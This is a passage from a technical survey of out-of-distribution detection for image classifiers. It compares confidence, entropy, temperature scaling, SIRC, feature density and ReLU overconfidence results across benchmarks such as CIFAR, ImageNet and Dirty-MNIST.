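| MCM | 79.7% / 73.6% | 75.9% / 79.5% | 81.0% / 78.3% |
| Max-logit | 79.4% / 74.4% | 77.2% / 77.9% | 75.9% / 78.7% |
| LogitGap, N = 200 | 76.8% / 76.4% | 72.4% / 81.3% | 76.4% / 80.0% |
| LogitGap, N = 88 | 77.4% / 76.5% | 72.0% / 81.5% | 75.4% / 80.3% |

LogitGap with N = 88 has an AUROC about two to three points above MCM's on each set. It still accepts about three-quarters of the anomalies, so an operator could not rely on it to catch such unfamiliar objects. On iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O, which are farther from ImageNet, LogitGap with N = 200 lowered average FPR95 only from MCM's 43.7% to 43.4%, and N = 88 lowered it to 41.1%. The gain was larger with ViT-L/14, a bigger version of CLIP, where average FPR95 on the three near-OOD sets fell from 70.6% to 64.6%.

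The next table shows how FPR95 for ViT-B/16 changes with N:

| Classes included | NINCO | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handful | 83.3% | 81.8% | 82.5% |
| About 95 | 77.3% | 71.9% | 75.5% |
| About 195 | 76.8% | 72.5% | 76.4% |
| About 395 | 76.4% | 73.4% | 77.6% |
| About 695 | 77.5% | 74.3% | 79.2% |
| Nearly all 1,000 | 79.7% | 75.9% | 81.0% |

Using too few classes hurts results more than using too many. The best N ranges from about 95 to 395, and results within that range differ by only one or two points. GEN uses the top 100 classes, which falls in the same range, although it used different classifiers and a different score.

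The improvement may have little to do with removing the softmax. If MCM used only the N largest similarities, at a high temperature, it would rank images exactly as LogitGap-N does. Liang and colleagues tested this kind of truncation on recordings of everyday sounds, with 25 classes as in-distribution data and 25 as anomalies. FPR95 was 26.4% for MCM, 27.9% for MCM using only the top five classes and 17.5% for LogitGap using the same five. They take this as evidence that LogitGap's advantage goes beyond truncation. But the two top-five methods would have the same FPR95 at a high temperature, so the 10-point difference suggests that they ran MCM at too low a temperature.

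### Conventional classifiers and the tail of the list

Liang and colleagues also tested LogitGap on ResNet-50 classifiers that they say were trained in the usual way, on in-distribution images only. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC averaged over six anomaly sets for the CIFAR classifiers and five for ImageNet.

| Training data | Softmax confidence | Max-logit | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.2% / 89.8% | 48.2% / 89.9% | 34.9% / 90.6% |
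| CIFAR-100 | 57.4% / 78.6% | 56.3% / 80.1% | 55.4% / 80.3% |
| ImageNet | 49.1% / 84.6% | 50.1% / 84.3% | 47.6% / 84.7% |

LogitGap has the best averages in all three rows, but the gains are smaller than with CLIP. On ImageNet, its AUROC is only 0.03 points higher than softmax confidence's. On SSB-hard, the set of anomalies closest to ImageNet, softmax confidence is better on both measures, with an FPR95 of 73.6% compared with 75.5% for LogitGap.

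For CLIP at least, the results with different N suggest that entropy over the whole list of classes includes a lot of noise. At high temperature, entropy ranks images by the variance of all K logits, only one of which belongs to the predicted class. With the average ImageNet values, the predicted class's similarity is 0.135 above the others and adds about 0.135²/1,000 = 0.000018 to the variance. If we assume a plausible standard deviation of 0.03 for the other 999 similarities, they contribute about 0.0009, or 50 times as much, so entropy mostly measures the spread of similarities to irrelevant class names.

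Adding this entropy to MCM could do more harm than adding it to ODIN's score on ten classes. At τ = 1 with 1,000 classes, the approximations for the two scores imply that a difference of 0.0001 in variance changes the sum as much as a difference of 0.05 in the gap, roughly the average difference between ImageNet and iNaturalist images. Neither Ming and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested such a sum. A fairer test would compute both terms over the top 100 or 200 classes, so that the tail could not dominate the entropy.

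## Side-by-side tests of the scores

Papers that introduce a new score usually choose their own networks, anomalies and settings, which makes their results hard to compare. The five studies below run many scores on the same networks. None of them tests the sum of confidence and entropy, but they show how much changing the temperature, or switching from confidence to entropy, affects detection.

### Temperature scaling on cleaner benchmarks

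In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 detection methods on four benchmarks. They left out the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images because of their artefacts. They trained three 18-layer ResNets for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and used a pretrained 50-layer ResNet for the full ImageNet.

Each benchmark has a near-OOD and a far-OOD group. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of objects from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say which images are semantically close to them, so Zhang and colleagues put the anomalies that detectors found harder in the near group and the easier ones in the far group.

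The table gives AUROC for near-OOD and then far-OOD images. "Fitted T" means softmax confidence after the temperature scaling of Guo and colleagues, which fits the temperature without anomalies.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, T = 1 | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Confidence, fitted T | 88.1% / 91.0% | 80.9% / 78.7% | 83.7% / 90.8% | 77.1% / 87.6% |
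| ODIN | 82.9% / 88.0% | 79.9% / 79.3% | 80.3% / 91.7% | 74.8% / 89.5% |
| Energy score | 87.6% / 91.2% | 80.9% / 79.8% | 82.5% / 90.9% | 75.9% / 89.5% |

A temperature fitted for calibration improved detection in all eight comparisons, although fitting for calibration does not guarantee this. The gains were small, ranging from 0.06 points on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 to 2.3 points on far-OOD images for ImageNet. Retraining the ImageNet classifier with AugMix, a method that mixes altered copies of each training image, raised the AUROC of plain confidence by about 1.5 points on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

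Despite its simplicity, confidence with a fitted temperature also does well on hard anomalies. It had the highest near-OOD AUROC of all 20 post-hoc methods on the 200-class benchmark and the third highest on the full ImageNet. On far-OOD images for the full ImageNet, however, it ranked only 13th of 19, more than eight points behind ASH, which simplifies a network's activations.

ODIN did worse than plain confidence on near-OOD images in all four benchmarks and better on far-OOD images in three. The near-OOD result agrees with the early experiments of Liang and colleagues, where the best temperature for held-out CIFAR-100 classes was 1. Generalized ODIN, whose temperature the network learns in training, also scored about five points below plain confidence on near-OOD images for the full ImageNet.

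ODIN's five-point loss on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 is still surprising. Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings of post-hoc methods on held-out anomalies. For CIFAR-10, these came from 20 TinyImageNet classes, so they resembled part of the near-OOD test. ODIN with T = 1 and no perturbation is identical to softmax confidence, so a search that included this setting would probably have selected it. The search may have covered only higher temperatures or nonzero perturbations, in which case a well-tuned ODIN could do better than the table shows.

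Far-OOD images can be harder to detect than near-OOD ones. On CIFAR-100, plain confidence had a lower AUROC on digits, house numbers, textures and scenes than on photographs of unfamiliar objects, although a person would find the digits much easier to reject.

The main comparison includes neither Shannon entropy nor GEN. The benchmark treats anomalies as the positive class. This doesn't affect AUROC, but it makes FPR95 the share of ordinary images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalies.

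### How far entropy leads confidence

In the *Generative Cross-Entropy* results described earlier, entropy did slightly better than confidence on CIFAR-10. The networks were trained five times with each of six losses, and both scores were computed from the softmax output without temperature scaling. The next table gives entropy's AUROC minus confidence's for each loss, calculated from the published averages. The last column shows how much the entropy result on house numbers varied between training runs.

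| Training loss | Lead on CIFAR-100 images | Lead on house numbers | Standard deviation on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.18 | 0.24 | 3.43 |
| Generative cross-entropy | 0.24 | 0.54 | 1.33 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 0.20 | 0.41 | 2.09 |
| Focal loss | 0.22 | 0.26 | 3.20 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.15 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Brier loss | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The lead ranges from 0.15 to 0.54 points. The variation between runs is larger than the lead in nine of the 12 comparisons, and reaches 3.95 points for confidence with focal loss. This doesn't show that the lead is due to chance, because both scores come from the same networks and a bad training run should lower both. Their standard deviations are similar for most losses, which fits this explanation. To judge the lead, we would need to know how much the difference between the two scores varies from run to run, which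 the paper doesn't report.

Other choices, such as the training loss, matter far more than the choice of score. Switching from focal loss to generative cross-entropy raised the entropy score's AUROC on house numbers from 87.6% to 94.9%. This 7.3-point gain is over 13 times the largest gain from switching scores. If confidence and entropy rank inputs so similarly on ten-class networks, their sum has little room to outperform both.

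### Twenty-two scores and no overall winner

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores, including softmax confidence, max-logit, the energy score, GEN, and the Shannon and Rényi entropies. Half use the network's outputs, and the other half use the features in its last hidden layer.

The tests used VGG-13, a 13-layer convolutional network trained in three ways, and a pretrained vision transformer (ViT) that was then fine-tuned. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 regrouped into its 20 broader categories, and TinyImageNet. Each training run was repeated with five random seeds.

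The anomalous datasets were grouped by their measured distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space, rather than divided into near and far by judgement. Four distance measures and a clustering algorithm were used to form near, mid and far groups. House numbers fell in the mid group for the CIFAR networks but in the far group for the TinyImageNet networks.

The tests used two measures of how many bad predictions get through as the detector accepts more inputs. Suppose a detector accepts 500 of 1,000 inputs, and 20 of the 500 are anomalies. AURC uses the share of accepted inputs that are bad, here 4%, while AUGRC uses the share of all inputs that are both accepted and bad, here 2%. Each measure averages its share over all possible thresholds, and lower is better.

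Such averages are hard to combine across datasets of different difficulty, so the comparison uses ranks:

1. For each combination of anomaly dataset, training data, training method and measure, rank the scores from best to worst.
2. Use the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
3. If they do, compare every pair of scores with Conover's test, at a significance level of 0.05.
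4. Report the best score together with others that do not differ significantly from it or from one another. These groups are called top cliques.

The leading scores depended on both the network and the anomalies:

| Inputs to reject | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own errors | GEN, softmax confidence, trained confidence outputs | GEN, softmax confidence |
| Near anomalies | Energy score, max-logit | No consistent leader |
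| Mid anomalies | Energy score and two feature-based scores, CTM and fDBD | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far anomalies | CTM, fDBD and NNGuide, all feature-based | pNML and two scores based on feature residuals |

CTM measures the cosine similarity between an image's features and the typical features of a class, and fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes. Kernel PCA reconstruction error measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features reproduce the new image's features.

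Softmax confidence and GEN led at detecting the classifier's own errors, but neither led in any of the anomaly groups. Shannon and Rényi entropy are not named among the leaders for any group. So GEN's advantage on ImageNet, described earlier, did not carry over to anomaly detection on these smaller datasets.

If a score is missing from a top clique, though, that is only weak evidence against the score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 231 pairs of scores, drawn from 22 scores, without adjusting the significance level in their main analysis. When they adjusted it as a check, every top clique kept its original members but could also gain others. The ranking also counts the AURC and AUGRC results for the same networks separately, although they are closely related, so the test may overstate the amount of evidence.

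Two features of the set-up could also affect the softmax scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned the temperature only on in-distribution images, so they did not choose it for detecting anomalies. Their anomaly datasets also include iSUN and resized LSUN, while Zhang and colleagues left such images out to avoid resizing artefacts.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would suit a given network. Their predictor uses eight measurements of how tightly the features of each class cluster and how well they line up with the classifier's weights. After training on the VGG-13 networks, it recommended about eight of the 22 scores for each ResNet-18 network. On near anomalies, the best score on its list was on average 0.93 AUGRC points worse than the best of all 22, while always using CTM was 2.08 points worse.

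This comparison makes the predictor look too good, because an operator with no anomalies to test on could not know which of the eight scores was best. Random lists of the same size are a fairer baseline, and they fell short by 1.46. On 47 ImageNet classifiers and the fine-tuned ViTs, the predictor's lists did about as well as random ones.

As Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe it, a larger test published in 2026 by Krumpl and colleagues also had no overall winner, because the best detector depended on how the classifier was trained. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet with different methods, using eight sets of anomalies. Average AUROC rose with the classifier's accuracy up to a point, but fell slightly for the most strongly regularised networks.

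### Rejecting errors as well as anomalies

In most of the tests so far, a detector is supposed to accept every in-distribution image, even those that the classifier mislabels. An operator who acts on the labels would rather reject the mislabeled images too. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) study the task of rejecting both mislabeled and out-of-distribution images. This task extends selective classification, in which a classifier can withhold a label.

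An accepted input costs nothing if its label is correct, β if it is in-distribution but misclassified, and 1 − β if it is an anomaly. The operator chooses β between 0 and 1 and wants to minimise the average cost of the accepted inputs:

R = [β × (accepted errors) + (1 − β) × (accepted anomalies)] / (all accepted inputs)

For example, if a detector accepts 900 correctly labelled images, 60 errors and 40 anomalies, R is 0.05 when β = 0.5. It falls to 0.044 when β = 0.2, because anomalies then count more than errors and the detector accepted fewer of them.

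A score can improve at anomaly detection while getting worse at this task. The usual AUROC counts misclassified photographs as in-distribution, so a score does better if it ranks them higher. Xia and Bouganis tested the energy score on a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with plant photographs from iNaturalist as the anomalies. The energy score beat confidence at ordinary anomaly detection because it gave misclassified images higher scores. It was no better than confidence at separating anomalies from correctly classified images.

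The tests used three types of network, with five training runs of each. The table gives results for the ResNet-50s, which misclassify 19% of test images. Correctly classified images are the positive class throughout, so FPR95 is the share of misclassified images or anomalies that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of correctly classified images. The anomaly columns show averages over nine datasets.

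| Score | AUROC, errors | FPR95, errors | AUROC, anomalies | FPR95, anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90.4% | 52.1% | 91.0% | 43.3% |
| Negative entropy | 90.1% | 54.1% | 91.8% | 38.2% |
| Energy score | 82.1% | 69.8% | 92.1% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 78.1% | 92.3% | 38.1% |

ViM adds a measure of unusual features to the energy score. Both ViM and the energy score detect anomalies slightly better than the softmax scores, but they are far worse at detecting errors.

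Confidence and entropy differ much less. Entropy has the higher AUROC on all nine sets of anomalies, by margins ranging from 0.3 points on a set of ImageNet classes similar to the 200 in training to 1.1 points on random noise. Confidence is slightly better at finding errors. The tradeoff is the same for the DenseNet-121 networks, where switching from confidence to entropy lowered FPR95 from 40.4% to 34.5% for anomalies but raised it from 51.9% to 53.4% for errors.

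Confidence should detect errors better than entropy does. If the softmax output gave the true probability of each class, confidence would equal the probability that the label is correct, and no other score could rank errors better on average. For example, the predicted label would be wrong half the time for both (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167). Entropy ranks the second output as more suspicious, which might help detect anomalies but not errors.

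Which score is better therefore depends on how common anomalies are. Out of 10,000 ordinary photographs, the ResNet-50 misclassifies 1,901. At the 95% threshold, entropy accepts about 37 more of these errors than confidence does, but about five fewer of every 100 anomalies. If accepting an error and accepting an anomaly are equally harmful, entropy is better when more than about 730 anomalies arrive with the 10,000 photographs. For anomalies from similar classes, where entropy's advantage is smaller, the break-even number is nearly 2,900. These numbers follow from the published rates and would change with a different threshold.

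### SIRC adds a score based on features

Xia and Bouganis wanted to detect more anomalies without losing the softmax scores' ability to find errors. Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), combines a softmax score S₁ with a score S₂ based on the network's features:

C = −(S₁max − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₁ is either confidence, whose maximum S₁max is 1, or negative entropy, whose maximum is 0. In the tests, S₂ was either the sum of the absolute feature values or a residual score that is low when the features contain a large component outside the main directions of the training features. Neither S₂ score detected errors better than chance, but each could help detect anomalies.

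The constants a and b come from in-distribution images. If S₂ has mean μ and standard deviation σ on these images, then a = μ − 3σ and b = 1/σ. The operator needs access to the features but no anomalous examples.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose μ = 100 and σ = 10, so that a = 70 and b = 0.1, and take three images that all have a confidence of 0.9:

| S₂ | Multiplier, 1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)) | Combined score C |
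|---|---|---|
| 100, typical of familiar images | 1.05 | −0.105 |
| 70, three standard deviations lower | 2.00 | −0.200 |
| 40, six standard deviations lower | 21.1 | −2.11 |

For images with ordinary features, the multiplier stays close to 1, so C ranks them almost exactly as confidence does. An image with very unusual features gets a much lower score, even though its confidence is unchanged.

A plain weighted sum, S₁ + cS₂, cannot behave in both of these ways. If c = 0.01, a rise in S₂ from 100 to 110, which is normal for familiar images, changes the sum as much as a rise in confidence from 0.9 to 1. This variation is unrelated to whether the label is correct, so it makes errors harder to find. A smaller c would make errors easier to find, but S₂ would then do less to expose anomalies. In SIRC, the same rise in S₂ has only as much effect as a rise in confidence from 0.9 to 0.903.

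In the ResNet-50 experiments, adding the residual score to confidence lowered FPR95 for anomalies from 43.3% to 35.0%. Adding it to entropy lowered FPR95 for anomalies from 38.2% to 30.1%. In both cases, FPR95 for errors changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, whereas switching from confidence to entropy makes errors harder to find.

Most of the gain came from images that look very different from the training data. Adding the residual score to entropy cut FPR95 from 51.6% to 4.9% on noise and from 30.8% to 15.7% on textures. On the similar ImageNet classes, where the residual score was worse than chance, FPR95 rose slightly, from 58.5% to 58.9%.

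SIRC also performs well when the feature-based score is misleading. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual score alone had an AUROC of 38%. ViM, which adds the residual score linearly to the energy score, accepted 44.6% of the frames, compared with 14.2% for the energy score alone. Combining the residual score with entropy through SIRC raised FPR95 only from 17.6% to 18.1%.

The 2018 sum combines confidence and entropy, which are both functions of the same softmax output. Unlike SIRC, it therefore cannot separate two inputs that have identical outputs but different features. It can still change the ranking of inputs with different outputs, but at T = 1 it would probably behave much like entropy, which tends to dominate the sum, and so share entropy's slight weakness at finding errors.

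SIRC's formula limits how much unusual features can lower the score when confidence is high. When confidence is exactly 1, the first factor is zero, so C is at its maximum however unusual the features are. An anomaly with a confidence of 0.999 and the very unusual features in the last row of the example still ranks level with an ordinary image with a confidence of 0.98.

### A high temperature can hide errors

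Raising the temperature often helps a detector find far anomalies, but a small experiment suggests that it can make the classifier's errors harder to find. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, Cacioli (2026) trained ten small predictive coding networks on CIFAR-10. Each had 2.1 million parameters, and their accuracy averaged 78.5%. Predictive coding networks are a less common type that learns by reducing the prediction errors between layers.

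The score was the difference between the two largest softmax probabilities, not the largest probability alone. AUROC here measures how well this difference separates correct predictions from wrong ones, on 1,280 test images:

| T | AUROC for error detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 83.0% |
| 5 | 80.5% |
| 10 | 79.3% |
| 15 | 78.9% |
| 30 | 78.4% |

Most of the decline in AUROC happens below T = 10. AUROC is only about one point lower at T = 2 than at T = 1. T = 2 is just above the range Dabah and Tirer found when calibrating larger networks. A temperature near 15 lowers AUROC by about five points. Cacioli chose this value to shrink the logits to the size of those in networks trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

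The test compared softmax with another way of finding errors, which measures how much conflict each candidate label causes inside the network. Softmax beat this method by 8.0 points at T = 1 but by only 2.7 points at T ≈ 15. Cacioli suggests that softmax after temperature scaling may be a fairer baseline for such comparisons. But for an operator who only wants to catch errors, the result is a reason to keep T near 1.

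The softmax formula helps to explain the decline. At high temperature, the difference between the two largest probabilities is approximately

(z₁ − z₂)/(KT)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two largest logits. The score then ranks images only by the gap between these logits and ignores all the others. At T = 1, the other classes also matter: if several of them have logits close to the top two, they take up some of the probability and shrink the difference. This information apparently helped to identify errors. As T approaches 0, the ranking again depends only on the gap between the two largest logits, so very low temperatures should do about as badly as very high ones. Cacioli did not test temperatures below 1.

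Softmax confidence has a different high-temperature limit, the distance from the largest logit to the mean of all the logits, so its decline could be smaller or larger. The evidence is also limited because all the networks have the same small architecture and training data, and because Cacioli added the temperature test after seeing the main results, outside the preregistered plan.

If larger networks behave similarly, a score computed at T = 1,000 would catch more far anomalies but let through more of the classifier's own mistakes. An operator could compute confidence twice from the same logits, at T = 1 to detect errors and at a higher temperature to detect anomalies, and reject any input that fails either test. The extra computation is negligible, but if each threshold rejects 5% of correctly classified images, the two together could reject up to 10%.

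## Inputs on which both scores fail

Confidence and entropy can disagree about moderately confident outputs, but hardly at all about very confident ones. In a classifier with K classes and confidence S, entropy is never below −log S and never above

−S log S − (1 − S) log(1 − S) + (1 − S) log(K − 1)

With ten classes and a confidence of 0.999, entropy is at most 0.010. An anomaly with that output appears normal on both scores, so adding them cannot expose it. An ordinary input with a confidence of 0.5 has an entropy of at least 0.69 and appears suspect on both. These limits hold at every temperature. Changing the temperature helps only if it reverses the two inputs' ranking, and for the inputs below it often does not.

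### Ambiguous digits

Some handwritten digits are halfway between a 4 and a 9. They are ordinary inputs for a digit classifier, and a good classifier should give each label a probability of about 0.5. Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection* that detectors based on predictive entropy, the entropy of an output averaged over several networks, wrongly flag such inputs as anomalies. They add that the usual benchmarks hide the problem because their images are too clean. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) also describes MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet as carefully curated, and notes that some images are ambiguous even to the most careful annotators.

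The underlying distinction is between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, and more training examples do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and it shrinks when similar examples join the training set. Anomaly detection needs the second kind. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, use a standard identity to separate the two in an ensemble:

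entropy of the average output = average entropy of the individual outputs + mutual information

The mutual information measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose two networks both output (0.5, 0.5) for an ambiguous digit, but for an anomaly one outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99). The average output is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, with an entropy of 0.69. The mutual information is 0 for the digit and 0.64 for the anomaly.

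Each network alone ranks the pair incorrectly, because its prediction is confident for the anomaly and uncertain for the digit. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have about the same predictive entropy but clearly different mutual information, at least one network in the ensemble gives the less familiar input the lower entropy. The leave-out ensemble of Vyas and colleagues has the same weakness, because it adds up each network's own confidence and entropy without measuring disagreement between networks.

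To test single networks, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which contains equal numbers of ordinary and ambiguous digits. They made each ambiguous digit by blending two real ones inside a generative model. An ensemble of digit classifiers then supplied several plausible labels for each image, and helped to filter out blends that looked like no digit at all. They trained three networks on the result, with pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as the anomalies:

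| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18, normalised | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Mukhoti and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe the entropy of clothing images as indistinguishable from that of digits. Half of the test digits are unambiguous. Even if entropy ranked all of those correctly against clothing images, an overall AUROC of 83% would mean that it ranked the ambiguous digits correctly in about two-thirds of pairs. A real stream of digits would also contain far fewer ambiguous ones than Dirty-MNIST does.

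Raising the temperature can help when an ambiguous input has two large logits, as it did with Liang and colleagues' dog that resembled a cat. It fails if the anomaly is confident enough. In this invented example, the digit has logits of 8 for two classes and 0 for the other eight, and a picture of a shoe has a logit of 12 for one class and 0 for the other nine:

| T | Confidence, digit | Confidence, shoe | Entropy, digit | Entropy, shoe |
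|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.99994 | 0.705 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 0.179 | 0.269 | 2.236 | 2.188 |
| 1,000 | 0.10064 | 0.10109 | 2.302580 | 2.302579 |

Both scores rate the shoe as more digit-like at all three temperatures. If the shoe's largest logit were 6 instead of 12, both scores would still rank the pair incorrectly at T = 1 but correctly at T = 1,000. For a smudge that could be almost any digit, all ten logits are nearly equal, and no temperature makes the output look confident.

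### Density instead of entropy

The last column of the Dirty-MNIST table comes from a method that uses entropy only for ambiguity. Mukhoti and colleagues record the features in the network's last convolutional layer for all training images and fit one Gaussian distribution to each class. For a new image with features z, they compute the density

q(z) = Σ π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), summed over the classes c

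where π_c is the share of training images in class c, and μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of their features. A low density marks the input as anomalous. If the density is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous or clear. The network computes its features before the logits, so the temperature has no effect on the density. An operator can therefore calibrate the softmax without disturbing the detector.

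Feature density works only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs different features from familiar ones. LeNet and VGG-16 did not, and on LeNet density did worse than entropy. The ResNet has skip connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can magnify differences between inputs. Together they make the network less likely to give a shoe and a digit the same features.

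Results on photographs were lower than the near-perfect 99.9%. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was 77.4% using the entropy of an ordinary network and 87.5% using the density of a normalised one. But entropy on the normalised network reached 85.4%, so most of the ten-point gain in this comparison came from normalising the network. On ImageNet-O, the collection of misleading photographs, density raised the AUROC of a ResNet-50 only from 50.7% to 59.4%.

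*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues against detecting anomalies from either a classifier's uncertainty or its features. Entropy and confidence measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, but a detector must determine whether the input comes from another distribution. Features have a similar problem, because a classifier need not learn features that its own classes do not require. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the anomalies. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, where chance is 50%.

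To estimate the best separation the features allow, they also trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet images and anomalies. It could not fully separate the harder sets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any detector based on features, but a nonlinear classifier might separate more. The result is still a serious problem for confidence and entropy, because the network computes its logits from those features by a linear step. An anomaly with the same features as an ordinary image has the same logits, so every softmax score is equal for the two at every temperature.

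### Inputs far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the most common kind of classifier network, built from ReLUs and linear steps, becomes more confident as inputs move away from its training data. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

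The proof follows an input x as a growing factor α multiplies it:

1. The regions are convex, so the straight path of αx cannot leave a region and return to it later. There are finitely many regions, so from some point on the path stays in one.
2. In that last region, the logit of class i is α(vᵢ · x) + aᵢ, where the weights vᵢ and the constant aᵢ no longer change.
3. For almost every x, one class has the largest vᵢ · x. Its lead over each of the other classes then grows in proportion to α, and its probability approaches 1.

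The theorem needs one condition, that no two classes have identical weights in the region. Hein and colleagues consider this very weak.

Now divide the logits by T. If gᵢ is the rate at which the lead over class i grows and cᵢ is the difference between the constants, the confidence is

S(αx; T) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(αgᵢ + cᵢ)/T)), where the sum covers every class except the predicted one

Every gᵢ is positive, so for any fixed T the exponentials go to zero as α grows. Confidence approaches 1 and entropy approaches 0, as they do at T = 1. Apart from the constants, multiplying the input by α has the same effect as dividing the temperature by α, so a large enough α cancels the effect of any temperature the operator chose in advance.

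A high temperature does not postpone the failure by much, because the threshold changes with the temperature. With ten classes, every gᵢ equal to 1 and no constants, the distant input reaches 99.9% confidence at α = 9.1 when T = 1, and at about α = 9,100 when T = 1,000. But it can pass the threshold with less than 99.9% confidence. If the largest logit gap of an ordinary image is 20, the distant input has higher confidence than that image at every temperature once α exceeds 20.

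Hein and colleagues measured how far one has to go. They took images of uniform random noise and found the smallest α at which each network was 99.9% confident. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. These inputs are not valid images, since most have pixel values above the maximum, and the theorem does not strictly apply to data with a limited range. Clipping the values back to the valid range did not remove the problem, however. At least 98.7% of the clipped images still had a confidence above 95% on all four networks. (At α = 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the result is a mostly white image with dark specks.)

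Hein and colleagues conclude that techniques working on the classifier's output cannot identify distant inputs. This is true of a detector that accepts every input scoring above a threshold. But an operator with access to the logits could also reject inputs whose logit gaps are much larger than any in the training data. A temperature that varies with the input might also help. ATS, for example, assigns an extremely high temperature to an image whose inner activations lie outside the range of the training images. Neither idea follows from Hein and colleagues' experiments, and both would need testing.

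The result matters more for measurements without a natural limit than for photographs. In *Know Your Limits* (2021), Ulmer and Cinà consider medical data, where a single value may be far outside the usual range. They extend the argument to inputs with only one extreme feature, and to ensembles. Under a similar condition on the weights, confidence, predictive entropy, mutual information, and the variance of the class probabilities across networks each approach a fixed value as the feature grows. They leave open whether the same holds for the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models.

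An ensemble can still flag some distant inputs through disagreement, because the fixed value its score approaches can be high. If three of five networks assign a probability approaching 1 to one class and the other two do so for another class, the average output approaches (0.6, 0.4), and both predictive entropy and mutual information approach 0.67. The summed score of Vyas and colleagues would not reflect this disagreement. Each network's confidence minus entropy approaches 1, so the total approaches its maximum of 5 even if the networks predict five different classes.

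Hein and colleagues' remedy is to add noise images to every training batch, search around each one for the nearby image on which the network is most confident, and penalise that confidence. For CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC of confidence against house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1% without lowering accuracy. It made almost no difference against CIFAR-100 photographs, where AUROC went from 85.6% to 85.2%. The network still became overconfident, but farther out, with the median α rising from 8.1 to 45.3.

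### Adversarial images

The inputs described so far defeat the detector by accident. Adversarial examples, which the survey by Bulusu and colleagues classes as intentional anomalies, are ordinary images to which an attacker has made limited changes to raise the classifier's confidence in a wrong label. The detector treats high confidence as a sign that an input is familiar, so the more the attack succeeds, the higher the image scores. By the limits given at the start of this section, its entropy must also fall.

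Hein and colleagues measured this on the same networks. The last two columns of the table give the AUROC of confidence for separating ordinary test images from adversarial ones, first for normal training and then for training with noise images:

| Training data | Mean confidence, ordinary images | Mean confidence, adversarial images | AUROC, normal training | AUROC, training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
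| MNIST | 99.1% | 99.9% | 35.8% | 69.2% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% | 0.4% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 99.9% | 1.0% | 26.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image scored as more familiar than the ordinary one in about 97% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random scoring. Training with noise images improved detection on all four datasets, even though the training included no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, however, the improvement only brought detection up to chance.

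Because the AUROC is near zero, treating extreme confidence as suspicious would catch these particular images. An attacker could still evade that check by making images that receive the same confidence as a typical photograph.

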